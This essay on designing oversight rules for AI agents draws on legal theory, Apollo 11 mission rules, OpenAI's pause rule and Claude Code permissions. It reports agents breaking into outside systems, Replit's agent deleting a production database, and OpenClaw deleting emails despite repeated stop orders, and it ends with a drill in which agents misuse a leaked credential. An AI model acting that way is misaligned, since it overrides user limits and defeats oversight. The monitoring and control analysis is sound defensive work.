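The legal scholar Louis Kaplow gave the classic account of why frequency matters in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, because lawmakers decide its content before anyone drives. A ban on driving at an "excessive" speed is a standard, because a court decides what counts as excessive afterward. Kaplow argued that rules cost more to create, while standards cost more each time someone has to interpret or apply them. Rules therefore tend to be better for situations that recur often in similar form, and standards for rare or varied ones.

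Yan's figures illustrate the savings on a small scale. By subtraction, writing four rules took participants about 31 seconds on average, and deciding the remaining prompts took about 98 seconds. People who approved every action spent 142 seconds. One simulated day was too short to establish that this difference is real, but if it is, the rules would save more time within a day than they took to write, and about seven minutes over ten days.

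Agents run shell commands constantly, but the commands vary widely, so people tend to write rules that are too broad. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any Python command, for example, which in practice permits almost anything. Anthropic's monitor now ignores such rules while it is running. A rule like this is easy to write and would look attractive if judged only by how often it applies, but it doesn't separate safe commands from dangerous ones.

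In one of the main replies to Kaplow, *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), David Weisbach argued that how often a transaction occurs isn't fixed, because taxpayers respond to the rules. If a tax rule treats a rare transaction too generously, more taxpayers will make it. Weisbach therefore defended using broad anti-abuse standards alongside detailed rules.

Agents can have a similar effect without intending to exploit a gap. In Ji and colleagues' tests, as besthub.dev reports, agents that lacked the expected command-line tool often edited files directly or ran short Python scripts. Edits inside the project made up 36.8 percent (93) of the actions that changed something. The monitor doesn't check those edits, because Anthropic assumes that developers can review them through version control. A supervisor who writes a rule for the usual route should therefore expect agents to use other routes more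 often.

### Binding oneself before the pressure comes

Rules can also protect people from decisions they would make under pressure and later regret. Thomas Schelling, in *Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice* (1984), discussed how people constrain their own later behavior, for example by putting the alarm clock across the room. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) takes its title from the best-known example, in which Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast because he expects to want to steer toward the Sirens once he hears them.

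The person supervising an agent often wants it to finish. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer facing a deadline who had stopped reading requests. A developer in that position is badly placed to decide whether to give the agent more access or restart it after a stop. The deadline has less influence if the developer has already decided what evidence a restart requires.

A rule protects people from pressure in the moment only if it is hard to abandon on the spot. Anthropic's monitor has a category of "hard denies," which includes sending code or secrets outside the company. Users can't approve these actions when the agent asks. They have to leave the monitored mode or run the command themselves, and the extra step gives them a moment to reconsider. An "ask" rule doesn't provide this protection, because it postpones the decision until the pressure is greatest.

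The usual objection is that the later self may know more and may be no weaker. Schelling took this seriously and discussed a woman who asks her obstetrician beforehand to withhold anesthetic, even if she begs for it during labor. It isn't obvious which request the doctor should honor. Elster had treated constitutions as a kind of self-binding, but in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he argued that they are often attempts to bind other people. Rules for agents often bind other people too, since the manager who writes them may never be at the console.

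Supervisors can partly answer this objection by asking what is likely to change between writing the rule and using it. If the main change will be that people want more strongly to continue, supervisors should fix the decision in advance. If people will learn facts they couldn't have known earlier, supervisors should leave it open. Yan's category of private information shows how hard this is to judge beforehand. Every private-data action in the simulated day was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without hindering the user's tasks. Even so, 23 of the 35 rule writers chose "ask." They didn't know what would happen that day, so keeping the choice may have seemed reasonable.

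### When an expert can beat a fixed rule

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple statistical methods predicted outcomes such as success in training or relapse into crime. In all but one, the statistical method did about as well as the clinicians or better.

Meehl also described when someone should override a formula. Suppose a formula predicts with 90 percent confidence that a professor will go to the movies on Friday. If an observer learns that the professor has just broken a leg, they should ignore the formula, which doesn't account for the injury. Meehl accepted such exceptions but thought they were rare and that clinicians who looked for them would find too many.

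Later reviews mostly supported him. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies and found that mechanical methods were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Mechanical methods were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies and clinicians in 6 to 16 percent, depending on the analysis. The two did about equally well in the rest. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) found an average advantage of about 13 percent for mechanical methods.

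Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than the better of the two working alone. If a monitor is more accurate than its supervisor at some task, letting the supervisor overrule it freely will probably make the results worse.

Robert Holt replied to Meehl in 1958 that many of the comparisons were unfair, because researchers built the formulas from cases with known outcomes, while clinicians often had to predict things they had never studied. A statistical rule for supervising agents also needs a record of similar cases and their outcomes. Supervisors have many such records for routine file edits, but few or none for a new kind of failure.

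Daniel Kahneman, who had studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who had studied skilled firefighters, tried to settle when intuition deserves trust. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that the environment must contain regular cues to what will happen, and that the person must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those cues. Firefighters and nurses can often meet both conditions, but stock pickers generally can't. Kahneman and Klein also warned that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether their judgment is sound.

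Permission prompts fail the second condition badly. At the rate in the worked example, a developer who answers 100 prompts a day would see one dangerous action every ten working days. If they approved it, they might not discover the mistake for weeks, if ever. They get much better practice at judging whether the agent's code does what they asked, because the tests and the finished program quickly show them whether they were right. It therefore makes sense to trust developers' judgment of the code more than their judgment of which actions are dangerous.

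Kahneman and Klein's conditions can rule out relying on intuition without providing an alternative. A supervisor who sees an agent do something new has neither trained intuition nor a tested rule for it, but must still decide. Automation can make this worse. Li and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which argued that automating a task reduces operators' chances to practice and leaves them the hardest exceptions. The human miss rate in the cost comparison may therefore rise as the team hands more routine decisions to rules, unless people get practice some other way.

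### What to fix and what to leave open

Most oversight decisions have one part that suits a rule and another that doesn't. The table applies the tests above to eight of them.

| Decision | Fix in advance | Leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing after an agent breaches a boundary | The agent stops and loses network access at once, without discussion | Why it happened, and how far the damage extends |
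| Network and credential limits | Which sites the agent can reach and which credentials it holds, with everything else closed | Whether a new task justifies more access |
| Irreversible deletion | No deletion without a backup, unless the user has named the exact item | Whether a named item should go |
| Spending caps | A limit per purchase and per day | Whether a purchase below the limit is worthwhile |
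| Widening permissions | Who may do it and for how long, and that the agent may never change its own permissions | Whether the task needs it |
| Restarting after a stop | The evidence required, and that the agent stays off until someone has reviewed it | Whether the evidence is convincing |
| Interpreting an ambiguous request | The agent asks before acting on any reading that would destroy or publish something | What the user meant |
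| Diagnosing unfamiliar behavior | The agent pauses and someone preserves the logs | The explanation, and what to do next |

Teams need to decide in advance when to pause an agent, but leave the diagnosis to live judgment. An agent can do more damage while people argue about what it is doing, and stopping it usually does little harm. Working out why it behaved that way may take days, and no one can write the answer beforehand, so the pause should not wait for a diagnosis.

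Deletion fails the feasibility test most clearly. Li and colleagues mention Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database without authorization during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The policy existed, but evidently nothing stopped the agent from violating it. A backup, unlike a prohibition, makes the deletion reversible and gives people time to decide.

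Spending caps are easy to enforce but crude. In Yan's simulated day, the agent tried to buy travel insurance for $12 and a lounge pass for $25. When asked, rule writers approved each purchase 61 percent of the time. A $10 cap would have stopped both purchases, but probably the airport ride as well. A cap limits the total loss and leaves the user to judge what is worth buying.

Ambiguous requests are the strongest case for live judgment. When Anthropic examined cases of overreach that its monitor had missed, the monitor had usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one example, a user said "clean up the PR," meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the monitor treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The user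 can settle such a question in a few words, so a rule only has to require the agent to ask.

A rule can also fix when a person must check the work and leave the verdict to them. Li and colleagues offer a formula for spacing these checks. Suppose each step of a task is correct with probability at least r, given that the earlier steps were correct. A stretch of L steps is then entirely correct with probability at least r<sup>L</sup>. To keep this above a target τ, the longest stretch between checks is

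L* = ⌊ln τ / ln r⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With r = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, someone should check at least every 13 steps.

In the same model, however, a single check at the end of a 100-step task leaves an error less than 1 percent of the time if the check repairs 99 percent of errors. Earlier checks are therefore useful mainly for catching mistakes before an irreversible step and for avoiding wasted work. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that schedules confirmations to minimize the expected time spent checking, diagnosing, correcting and redoing a task. In an experiment with 48 participants, tasks took 13.54 percent less time with this schedule than with a single check at the end, and 81 percent of participants preferred it. But one participant in the preliminary interviews said that doing the task alone would be better than checking every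 step.

### Granting autonomy in stages

Supervisors can adjust an agent's permissions over time. Under graduated autonomy, an agent starts with tight limits and many approval requirements, which its supervisors relax as it shows it is reliable. This lets people turn their attention from actions that have proved safe to the rest. It also means the agent has to earn broad access that it might otherwise have had by default.

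Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, formalize the case for more autonomy. At each step in their model, an agent either acts or asks, while a person either trusts it or oversees it. The person can correct an action only if the agent asks and the person is overseeing. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions on the two sides' rewards, when the agent gains by acting alone more often, doing so can't make the person worse off. One condition is that asking lowers the agent's reward.

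They also trained an agent and an overseer in a simulated grid with patches of lava. The overseer could only pick at random among moves that avoided immediate danger, yet the pair learned to complete the task without entering the lava. The agent learned to ask the overseer near danger and to act alone elsewhere.

Overman and Bayati present their conditions as specifications for a designer to meet, and don't assume that they hold naturally. The person in their model can't override an agent that chooses to act, so the guarantee depends on the agent having the right incentives. Supervisors of real agents usually can't be sure that it does.

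The main objection to staged autonomy is that permissions granted early may not suit later situations. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions. Only six clearly allowed users to change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Two other systems updated their rules from a user's choices but gave the user no way to prevent or reverse the updates. Michael and Roesner object that such systems treat a one-time decision as if it applied in all future circumstances.

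Commercial agents generally did better on this point, with exceptions. When Michael and Roesner tested Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, in May and June 2026, they found no way within the app to withdraw its access to a folder. New sessions started without the access, but old sessions still had it when a user reopened them.

A good record on one task is also weak evidence about another. An agent that has edited test files safely for a month has shown little about how it handles customer data. As Salerno and colleagues point out, an agent can respect every permission boundary and still go beyond its task, so a record without violations may leave out the problem the supervisor cares about.

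These objections are strongest against broad permissions that never expire. Yan suggests a narrower kind. After a user repeatedly approves messages to one recipient, the software proposes an "allow" rule for that recipient. The user confirms the rule, and messages to new recipients still need approval. Permissions could also lapse when the task, the data or the model changes. But each lapse would bring back a prompt, and if permissions lapsed too often, users would go back to approving prompts without reading them.

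## Writing a rule and testing it in simulation

The first draft of a rule will probably contain mistakes, and NASA's procedure for Apollo allowed time to correct them. Controllers spent months drafting the rules for each flight and about 90 days testing them in simulated missions. They were still replacing pages two weeks before Apollo 11 launched.

### From general policy to a specific rule

The rules for the lunar module's descent show how general policy led to specific rules. NASA headquarters' policy of putting the crew's safety first was the basis for the Flight Director's guideline on failures during the descent, which favored aborting in the first five minutes and landing after that. Controllers then applied the guideline to individual pieces of equipment. For example, the lunar module had two systems for firing the explosive charges that separated its upper and lower stages. NASA's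 rule book for Apollo 11 required the crew to abort if one system failed in the first five minutes and to continue if it failed later. If both failed, the crew had to abort at any point in the descent.

Keyser divides the preparation into three phases. The first began about two years before a new program's first launch. Planners studied how failures on board or on the ground could affect the mission and worked out limits that the flight had to stay within. They first tried to satisfy each limit by changing the mission design, and if that didn't work, they wrote a rule. Sometimes they couldn't write an adequate rule either, and had to change the flight profile or the way the crew operated the spacecraft. Some of the limits later became criteria for go/no-go decisions.

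The second phase began about six months before each flight, when NASA assigned its detailed objectives. Controllers and other specialists then wrote the specific rules, using manufacturers' specifications and the results of tests, engineering simulations and training. The astronauts' procedures were being developed at the same time, so the crew and the controllers had to tell each other about changes.

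In the last 90 days, controllers and astronauts used the rules in simulated missions. They found rules that were wrong and situations no rule covered. Keyser adds that they often found rules nobody could carry out, because there was too little time or the data were inadequate. The Flight Director led reviews of the changes, first in Houston and then across NASA, and the teams went back to the simulator. This cycle continued until liftoff, and Keyser thought it gave the rules "their finest critique."

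The surviving editions for Apollo 11 fit this timetable. NASA's *Apollo Flight Mission Rules* (1969) is dated April 16, 91 days before launch, and has a preface announcing "an extensive evaluation" in simulations. NASA issued the "final" edition on May 16 and revised it on June 20 and July 3. The July revision alone replaced more than 60 pages. Even then, a few limits were missing. The rule for declaring the lunar module's backup guidance system unfit during ascent listed all three velocity limits as "TBD," so nobody could have applied it as written.

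### How the telemetry rule changed

The Apollo 11 rule on losing the lunar module's telemetry was originally much stricter. According to Keyser, mission planners worked out which way the spacecraft would point during its descent and found that the ground would lose telemetry and tracking between 50,000 and 20,000 feet for landing sites beyond 20 degrees of longitude, east or west.

The lunar module's contractors proposed several remedies, including turning the spacecraft during that stretch to point its antenna in a better direction. The program office refused to change the hardware or software because of the weight, cost and delay. The astronauts agreed, and also objected to any restriction on the spacecraft's attitude, at least until simulations showed it would work. They thought voice contact alone was safe enough between those altitudes.

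The flight controllers asked the planners for continuous telemetry and tracking during the descent and ascent. Under their first draft of the rule, the descent could not begin or continue without both.

After everyone involved had talked through what various failures would mean without communications, the crew agreed to turn the spacecraft if necessary. Simulated descents then led the teams to conclude that they did not absolutely need constant coverage, though controllers still needed adequate data for each go/no-go decision about continuing the descent.

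Under the final rule, in the May 16 edition, losing low-rate telemetry alone was not a reason to stop. How the rule handled the other cases depended on the phase of flight.

| Phase | High-rate telemetry lost | All telemetry lost |
|---|---|---|
| Undocked, before powered descent | Return to the command module | Return to the command module |
| Powered descent, before the crew takes over manually | Abort | Abort and dock as soon as practicable |
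| After the crew takes over, at about 500 feet | Continue | Continue |
| On the Moon | Continue | Lift off at the next opportunity |

Keyser doesn't explain why the dividing line was at manual takeover. Other rules in the book used the same line, and after that point no trajectory or guidance problem was a reason to abort. By then the crew were flying the landing themselves, so data on the ground would probably have helped them little.

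The printed rule is also stricter than Keyser's account suggests. It called for an abort after any loss of telemetry above 500 feet, which is odd if constant telemetry wasn't essential. The controllers may have understood "loss" to mean a lasting one, but the rule gives no duration, so its wording covers both a two-second dropout and a dead transmitter. The rule for the landing radar was clearer. It called for an abort if the radar had locked on but the computer had failed to use its altitude data for 60 seconds.

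### The program alarms

Apollo 11's simulations exposed a more serious gap 11 days before launch. Smithsonian Magazine's *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)* describes a simulated landing on July 5, 1969, with the astronauts Dave Scott and Jim Irwin standing in for the crew. The simulation supervisor, Richard Koos, set off alarm 1201 in the lunar module's computer. Steve Bales, the guidance officer, couldn't work out what it meant and called an abort, which turned out to be unnecessary. Koos reprimanded Bales and the flight director, Gene Kranz, and gave the team four more hours of training on program alarms the next day.

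The alarm meant that the computer had more work than it could hold. According to Discover's *Apollo 11's "1202 Alarm" Explained*, the computer needed a free space in its memory for each new job, and its designers at MIT intended that the memory would never fill up. When it did, the computer dropped low-priority jobs and kept running the essential ones, so it could still guide a landing.

Kranz told the controllers to prepare a response to every program alarm. Jack Garman, an engineer who supported Bales from a back room, wrote a list by hand, and Monash Lens' *Koos control* reports that someone stapled it into the manual at the last minute. An article reposted in the forum thread *Apollo 11* quotes Bales as saying that most of the roughly 40 alarms were innocuous and that about 10 required judgment. Garman recalled that the notes for those 10 were to proceed "if the alarm doesn't happen too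 often and nothing else seems wrong."

On July 20, the real lunar module's computer raised a 1202 alarm, which had the same general meaning as the 1201, 316 seconds into the descent. According to *Apollo 11's Momentous Landing Came Down to One Tough Call*, Neil Armstrong asked Mission Control for "a reading" on it. Bales later estimated that they had 10 to 15 seconds to respond. He called to Garman, who recognized the alarm from his list as a temporary overload, and Bales gave the "go." The alarm came back 40 seconds later, but the crew kept going and landed.

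The accounts differ on some details. History Answers' *By jove, we actually did it* identifies the simulated alarm as 1202. Kranz told HuffPost that the failed simulation was the team's final training run, which is hard to reconcile with four more hours of training the next day. Monash Lens puts the simulation 15 days before the landing, which supports the date of July 5. Much of the detail comes from people recalling events decades later, but the accounts agree that the abort came first, then the list, then the successful landing.

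The rule book helps explain Bales's difficulty. Its trajectory section listed nine reasons to terminate the powered descent, not counting problems with the landing radar, and none of the nine was a program alarm. NASA had revised that page only two days before the simulation. Another rule in the section barred using the computer to control a maneuver after a "computer program failure," but didn't list which alarms counted as one.

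The book also contained a general guideline that controllers should, where possible, have two independent indications of a failure before requesting an abort. In the accounts of the simulation, Bales seems to have had only the alarm. Under Garman's notes, an alarm was a reason to stop only if it kept recurring or something else looked wrong, which brought the response back into line with the guideline. Controllers still had to judge what counted as "too often."

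NASA credits Garman's preparation with preventing an abort. That is plausible, since 10 to 15 seconds is little time to work out what an unfamiliar alarm means, but nobody can know what Bales would have done without the list. The alarm also came 16 seconds after the point in the descent when the guidelines began to favor landing over aborting, though a real failure of the guidance computer could still have justified an abort.

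The episode is good evidence that simulation can find a gap that years of planning have missed, but weaker evidence that it finds most such gaps. Garman himself had helped the trainers set up the alarm, according to *Jack Garman, NASA Engineer Who 'Saved' Apollo 11 from Alarms*. If nobody had thought to include it, the controllers would have first seen it during the landing.

### The parts of a usable rule

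A rule that people can follow under pressure needs seven parts. The examples in the table come from the Apollo 11 book.

| Part | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The lunar module has no landing-radar data by 10,000 feet | People argue about whether the rule applies |
| Measurement | If readings on board and on the ground conflict, the one on board counts | Two people with different readings reach different decisions |
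| Deadline | The descent engine must reach full thrust within 26 seconds of its planned ignition | People keep checking until it is too late to act |
| Action | Abort, then dock as soon as practicable | People agree that something is wrong but respond in different ways |
| Default action | If three calculations of a certain rendezvous maneuver all disagree, use the command module's | Whatever is already happening continues |
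| Authority | Three named controllers in Houston can request a launch abort, but only the crew or an automatic system can start one | People wait for each other, or give conflicting orders |
| Written rationale | A late launch abort would depend on the thrusters that had failed | People can't tell whether the rule suits a case its authors didn't foresee |

For each part of the spacecraft, the Apollo book also listed the instruments that controllers needed to observe the triggers, and the rules that depended on those instruments. Losing a mandatory instrument before launch could stop the countdown. A team supervising agents could similarly refuse to start a run until it has checked that the logs its rules depend on are working.

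Deadlines have to allow for slow data and slow people. Most limits in the Apollo book were the actual limits of the vehicle, with no margin for delay, so a controller who waited for the limit would act too late. One exception was a boundary for aborting the descent, which controllers moved 20 seconds earlier. If a quantity rises at a rate r toward a limit L, and detecting and stopping it takes a time d, then the trigger should be no higher than

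L − rd

Suppose an agent spends $50 a minute on computing and its owner wants to lose no more than $1,000. If billing data arrive six minutes late and stopping the agent takes two more, the rule should trigger when reported spending reaches $600, because the agent spends $400 in those eight minutes. With a trigger of $1,000, the owner would lose $1,400.

Some rules make little sense without their rationale. Early in the launch, losing helium pressure in both sets of the command module's thrusters was a reason to abort, but later the same failure was a reason to continue. The book explained that a late abort would need those thrusters, whereas the crew could reach orbit and come home using the thrusters on another part of the spacecraft.

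### OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule

In August 2026, after its agents broke into outside systems, OpenAI published a rule for pausing its own models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that watch a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

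SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes the teams as "required" to pause, but OpenAI's own wording is the weaker "expected to pause." The rule may change soon, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework.

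The rule's best feature is that it places the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Suppose that after 30 minutes the investigators think an alert is probably false but can't explain one of the log entries. Under OpenAI's rule, they should pause the activity, whereas a rule that required proof of a violation would let it continue. Apollo's guideline on abort requests put the burden on whoever wanted to stop, by calling for two independent signs of failure. Both choices are reasonable, since an unnecessary pause usually does far less harm than an unnecessary abort.

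How much proof is enough depends on the word "conclusively," which OpenAI doesn't define. One way to make it precise is to compare the costs of the two mistakes. Let q be the probability, after the investigation, that the violation is real. Let H be the harm from letting a real violation continue and F the cost of an unnecessary pause. Pausing has the lower expected cost when

q > F / (F + H)

If H is 99 times F, the teams should pause unless they are at least 99 percent sure that the alert is false. If H is 999 times F, the threshold rises to 99.9 percent. Nobody can estimate these probabilities that precisely in half an hour, so a practical rule would specify the evidence needed to clear an alert. For example, it could require a record of a scheduled security test that matches the suspicious traffic, plus confirmation from the person running the test.

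"False positive" is ambiguous too. An agent might cross a boundary but do no damage, or cross it because a researcher asked it to. On a literal reading, neither alert is false and the teams should pause, but a researcher keen to finish an experiment could easily argue otherwise. OpenAI's description also omits who decides when the three teams disagree, how much "the activity" covers and what evidence would allow a restart. The company may have settled these questions in internal documents.

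The 30 minutes are not the whole delay. OpenAI has a separate goal of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity. The time from the start of a violation to the pause is therefore

t<sub>detect</sub> + t<sub>alert</sub> + t<sub>decide</sub> + t<sub>pause</sub>

where t<sub>detect</sub> is the time before the monitoring system surfaces the activity. If the alert and the decision each take the full 30 minutes, the total is an hour plus the time for detection and for carrying out the pause. In that hour, an agent that runs a command every 10 seconds could run 360 of them. The most serious alerts may go out much faster, but OpenAI gives no separate figure for them, and the alerting goal is only something the company aims for. It also doesn't specify whether the second 30 minutes begin when the system sends the page or when someone reads it.

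If nobody answers the page, nobody has shown that the alert is false, so the activity should stop. But the rule relies on the paged teams to pause the activity, so it may continue unless software pauses it.

OpenAI could pause the activity as soon as the alert goes out and use the 30 minutes to decide whether to resume. This would remove t<sub>decide</sub> from the delay. Ten false alerts a week would then interrupt at most five hours of work, if the teams cleared each one on time. OpenAI hasn't published its number of false alerts, so outsiders can't tell whether waiting to pause prevents enough interruptions to be worthwhile. The company already accepts a large overhead for safety, estimating that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Its sandboxes and network controls should limit the damage while people investigate. Without them, the rule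 would offer little protection against any harm that takes less than an hour.

### A model rule for coding agents

Teams that supervise agents rarely have two years to prepare, but they can rehearse more cheaply than NASA could, because a copy of a software system costs much less than a spacecraft simulator. Suppose a company runs 40 coding agents, each in its own sandbox, and gives each agent credentials, such as passwords and access keys, for its current task only. The company worries that agents might use credentials that belong to someone else, so it drafts this rule:

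| Part | First draft |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An agent uses a credential that the company did not issue to it for its current task |
| Measurement | The access server's log, which records the credential and the sandbox behind every request. One entry is enough |
| Deadline | Software acts within 10 seconds of the request. The on-call engineer begins a review within 30 minutes |
| Action | Suspend the agent, cut off its network access, and save its files and logs |
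| Default action | The agent stays suspended until someone completes the review |
| Authority | The software or any on-call engineer may suspend an agent. Only the head of security may restart it |
| Written rationale | An agent with someone else's credential can get around every limit set for its task. A mistaken suspension costs a few hours of one agent's work |

The company tests the rule on a copy of its systems filled with dummy data. The person running the drill leaves a database password in a configuration file and doesn't tell the on-call engineer.

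| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Agent 12 finds the password and copies it into a notes file that all the agents share |
| 10:01:30 | Agent 12 uses the password to read the customer database |
| 10:01:38 | The software suspends agent 12 and pages the engineer |
| 10:04:10 | Agent 27 finds the password in the notes and reads the same database |
| 10:04:18 | The software suspends agent 27 |
| 10:06:50 | Agent 31 uses the password to delete a table of customer records |
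| 10:06:58 | The software suspends agent 31 |
| 10:09:00 | The engineer reads the first page and cancels the password |

The software met its deadline all three times and the engineer responded well within 30 minutes, but the table was still lost. The people who wrote the rule had imagined a single misbehaving agent, so the action they specified stopped that agent but left the password working for the other 39.

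They rewrite the action: "Cancel the credential. Then suspend the agent, cut off its network access, and save its files and logs. Remove any copies of the credential from shared files." In a second drill, the software cancels the credential at 10:01:38, so agents 27 and 31 cannot use it. But the cancellation also stops the company's release program, which had been using the same credential legitimately. They add that the on-call engineer may issue a replacement to that program, but not to any agent.

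The corrected rule still lets agent 12 read the database once, because a rule triggered by the use of a credential can't prevent the first use. The company can prevent that first read by making the server reject any credential that comes from the wrong sandbox. Apollo's planners looked for such design changes before they wrote a rule. The company should also keep the rule but have a rejected attempt trigger it, because an agent that tries someone else's credential may next try something that the server doesn't block.

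## Who carries out the rule

In the credential example, software suspended the agent and a person decided whether to restart it. The company could also have told its agents not to use other people's credentials, or had a second AI model watch for it. These options differ in how fast they respond and how they tend to fail.

| Who carries out the rule | Speed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, following a written instruction | No added delay | Loses or misreads the instruction |
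| Ordinary software | Usually a fraction of a second | Applies the rule's wording to cases its author didn't foresee |
| Another AI model | One more call to a model, usually seconds | Misjudges what the user agreed to |
| A person | About 9 to 33 seconds per prompt in experiments, if already watching | Approves by habit, or isn't there |

### Rules given to the agent as text

The easiest way to give an agent a rule is to write it in the prompt or in a file of standing instructions. The rule can then be subtle in ways that are hard to express as a software setting, such as "Don't email anyone who might find this upsetting." But the text affects only what the model tries to do. Instructions don't change what Claude Code allows, as Anthropic explains in its documentation on permissions.

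Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, is the safety researcher whose agent deleted messages from her inbox. Willison reproduces her posts about it from February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a long session to make room for more. Yue wrote that the agent lost her instruction to wait at that point. It then started deleting every old message that wasn't on its list to keep.

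At 6:00 p.m., Yue asked the agent from her phone what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop. It kept deleting emails, so she ran to the computer. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent had deleted hundreds of emails before she stopped it by killing the processes on the machine.

She wasn't certain of the cause. She had earlier removed every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but said she might have missed one. Under either explanation, nothing outside the model required her approval before a deletion. Her orders to stop had the same weakness, because they were also messages to the agent. Killing the processes worked because it didn't depend on how the model responded.

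The weeks of success with the test inbox were weak evidence because that inbox was apparently too small to trigger compaction. A test on a full-size copy of the real inbox might have revealed the problem harmlessly.

Afterward, the agent apologized and told Yue it had saved a "hard rule" in its memory to get approval before acting. The rule was another written instruction, which the agent could also lose or disregard. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, advises OpenClaw users to add controls outside the agent, such as a workflow that requires a person's approval for specific actions. Yue only wanted suggestions, so an account that could read her email but not delete it would have been enough.

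Written instructions are still worth having, because an agent that rarely attempts something forbidden leaves less for other safeguards to catch. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI replaced the lighter instructions it gives research models with the instructions and harness from its Codex product. It found that this could reduce the models' tendency to break into systems outside a cybersecurity test to less than 1 percent of the baseline. OpenAI changed the instructions and harness together, so the instructions may not account for the whole reduction.

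### Limits that software enforces

An enforced limit takes effect after the model has decided what to do. The model proposes a tool call, and a separate program checks it against the user's rules before it runs. Yan built this program as a proxy, which sits between the agent and the tools and forwards each call, blocks it or asks the user. As long as the agent can reach the tools only through the proxy, the limit applies even if the model forgets the rule.

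One call can match several rules. Emailing someone a bank statement both sends information and uses private data. If the user has chosen "ask" for sending and "never" for private data, Yan's proxy blocks the call, because the most restrictive matching rule takes priority. Adding a permission later therefore can't accidentally cancel a prohibition.

The disadvantage is that users can't easily make exceptions. Claude Code first checks rules that forbid an action, then rules that require asking, then rules that allow it, and applies the first match even if a later rule is more specific. For example, if a user forbids all commands for Amazon's cloud service, a narrower rule allowing the agent to list stored files has no effect. The user has to rewrite the prohibition so that it doesn't cover listing files.

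Other products use a different order. According to Docker's *Permissions*, Docker's agent software checks prohibitions first, but then checks "allow" before "ask." An action that matches both an "allow" rule and an "ask" rule would run without a prompt in Docker's software but would trigger one in Claude Code. A team that copies its rules from one product to the other could lose a checkpoint without noticing.

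The software also needs a default for actions that no rule covers. Yan's proxy asks the user, as it does when it can't classify a tool confidently or the classification fails. That works only if someone is there to answer. For unattended runs, Claude Code has a mode that refuses any action that would otherwise prompt the user. An agent in this mode won't stall waiting for an answer, but it may fail at a legitimate task because nobody thought to allow one of the steps.

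Ordinary software applies a rule exactly as written, so a rule that describes the usual form of an action can fail when the agent uses another. Claude Code's rules for shell commands match the command's text. Anthropic warns that such a rule may not match the same program invoked in a different form, and so "isn't a security boundary around the program." For limits that have to hold, it recommends a sandbox, where the operating system restricts file and network access however the command is written. Lecture slides from UT Austin similarly distinguish what an agent can access from when it must ask for approval. A badly written approval rule can't expose the production database if the agent has no access to it.

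### Matching tools to plain-language rules

Software can enforce "never delete anything" only if it can identify which tools delete things. Tools come from many developers, and a tool's name doesn't always show what it does. Yan's proxy therefore has an AI model read each tool's name, description and input format, and label what the tool can do. Ordinary code then applies the user's rules to those labels.

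To test the labels, Yan had three people independently classify 120 tools, chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Yan used 20 to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 for the test. The model agreed with the people on the main type of action for 90 percent of those 100 tools, but on the complete set of action types for only 69 percent. Simpler methods did worse. For example, searching for keywords such as "delete" gave the complete set for 43 percent of all 120 tools, compared with 72.5 percent for the model.

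Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The proxy failed to stop 14 percent of the tools of the forbidden type and needlessly stopped 4 percent of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the share of forbidden tools that could pass without review to 11 percent, but raised needless interruptions to 7 percent.

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how common the forbidden tools are and how well the user answers. Suppose a share p of tools belongs to the forbidden type, and the user refuses a share c of the ones the proxy would otherwise have missed. If a missed tool does harm H and a needless interruption costs F, asking is worthwhile when

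0.03pcH > 0.03(1 − p)F, or H/F > (1 − p)/(pc)

If one tool in ten is forbidden and the user refuses every forbidden tool when asked, asking is worthwhile only if a miss does more harm than nine needless interruptions. Yan's rule writers refused only about a third of the overreach they were asked about, which would raise the threshold to about 27. That is still low for a tool that can delete files or spend money, since an interruption takes seconds. However, these error rates are per tool, not per call, and an agent may call one tool hundreds of times and another never.

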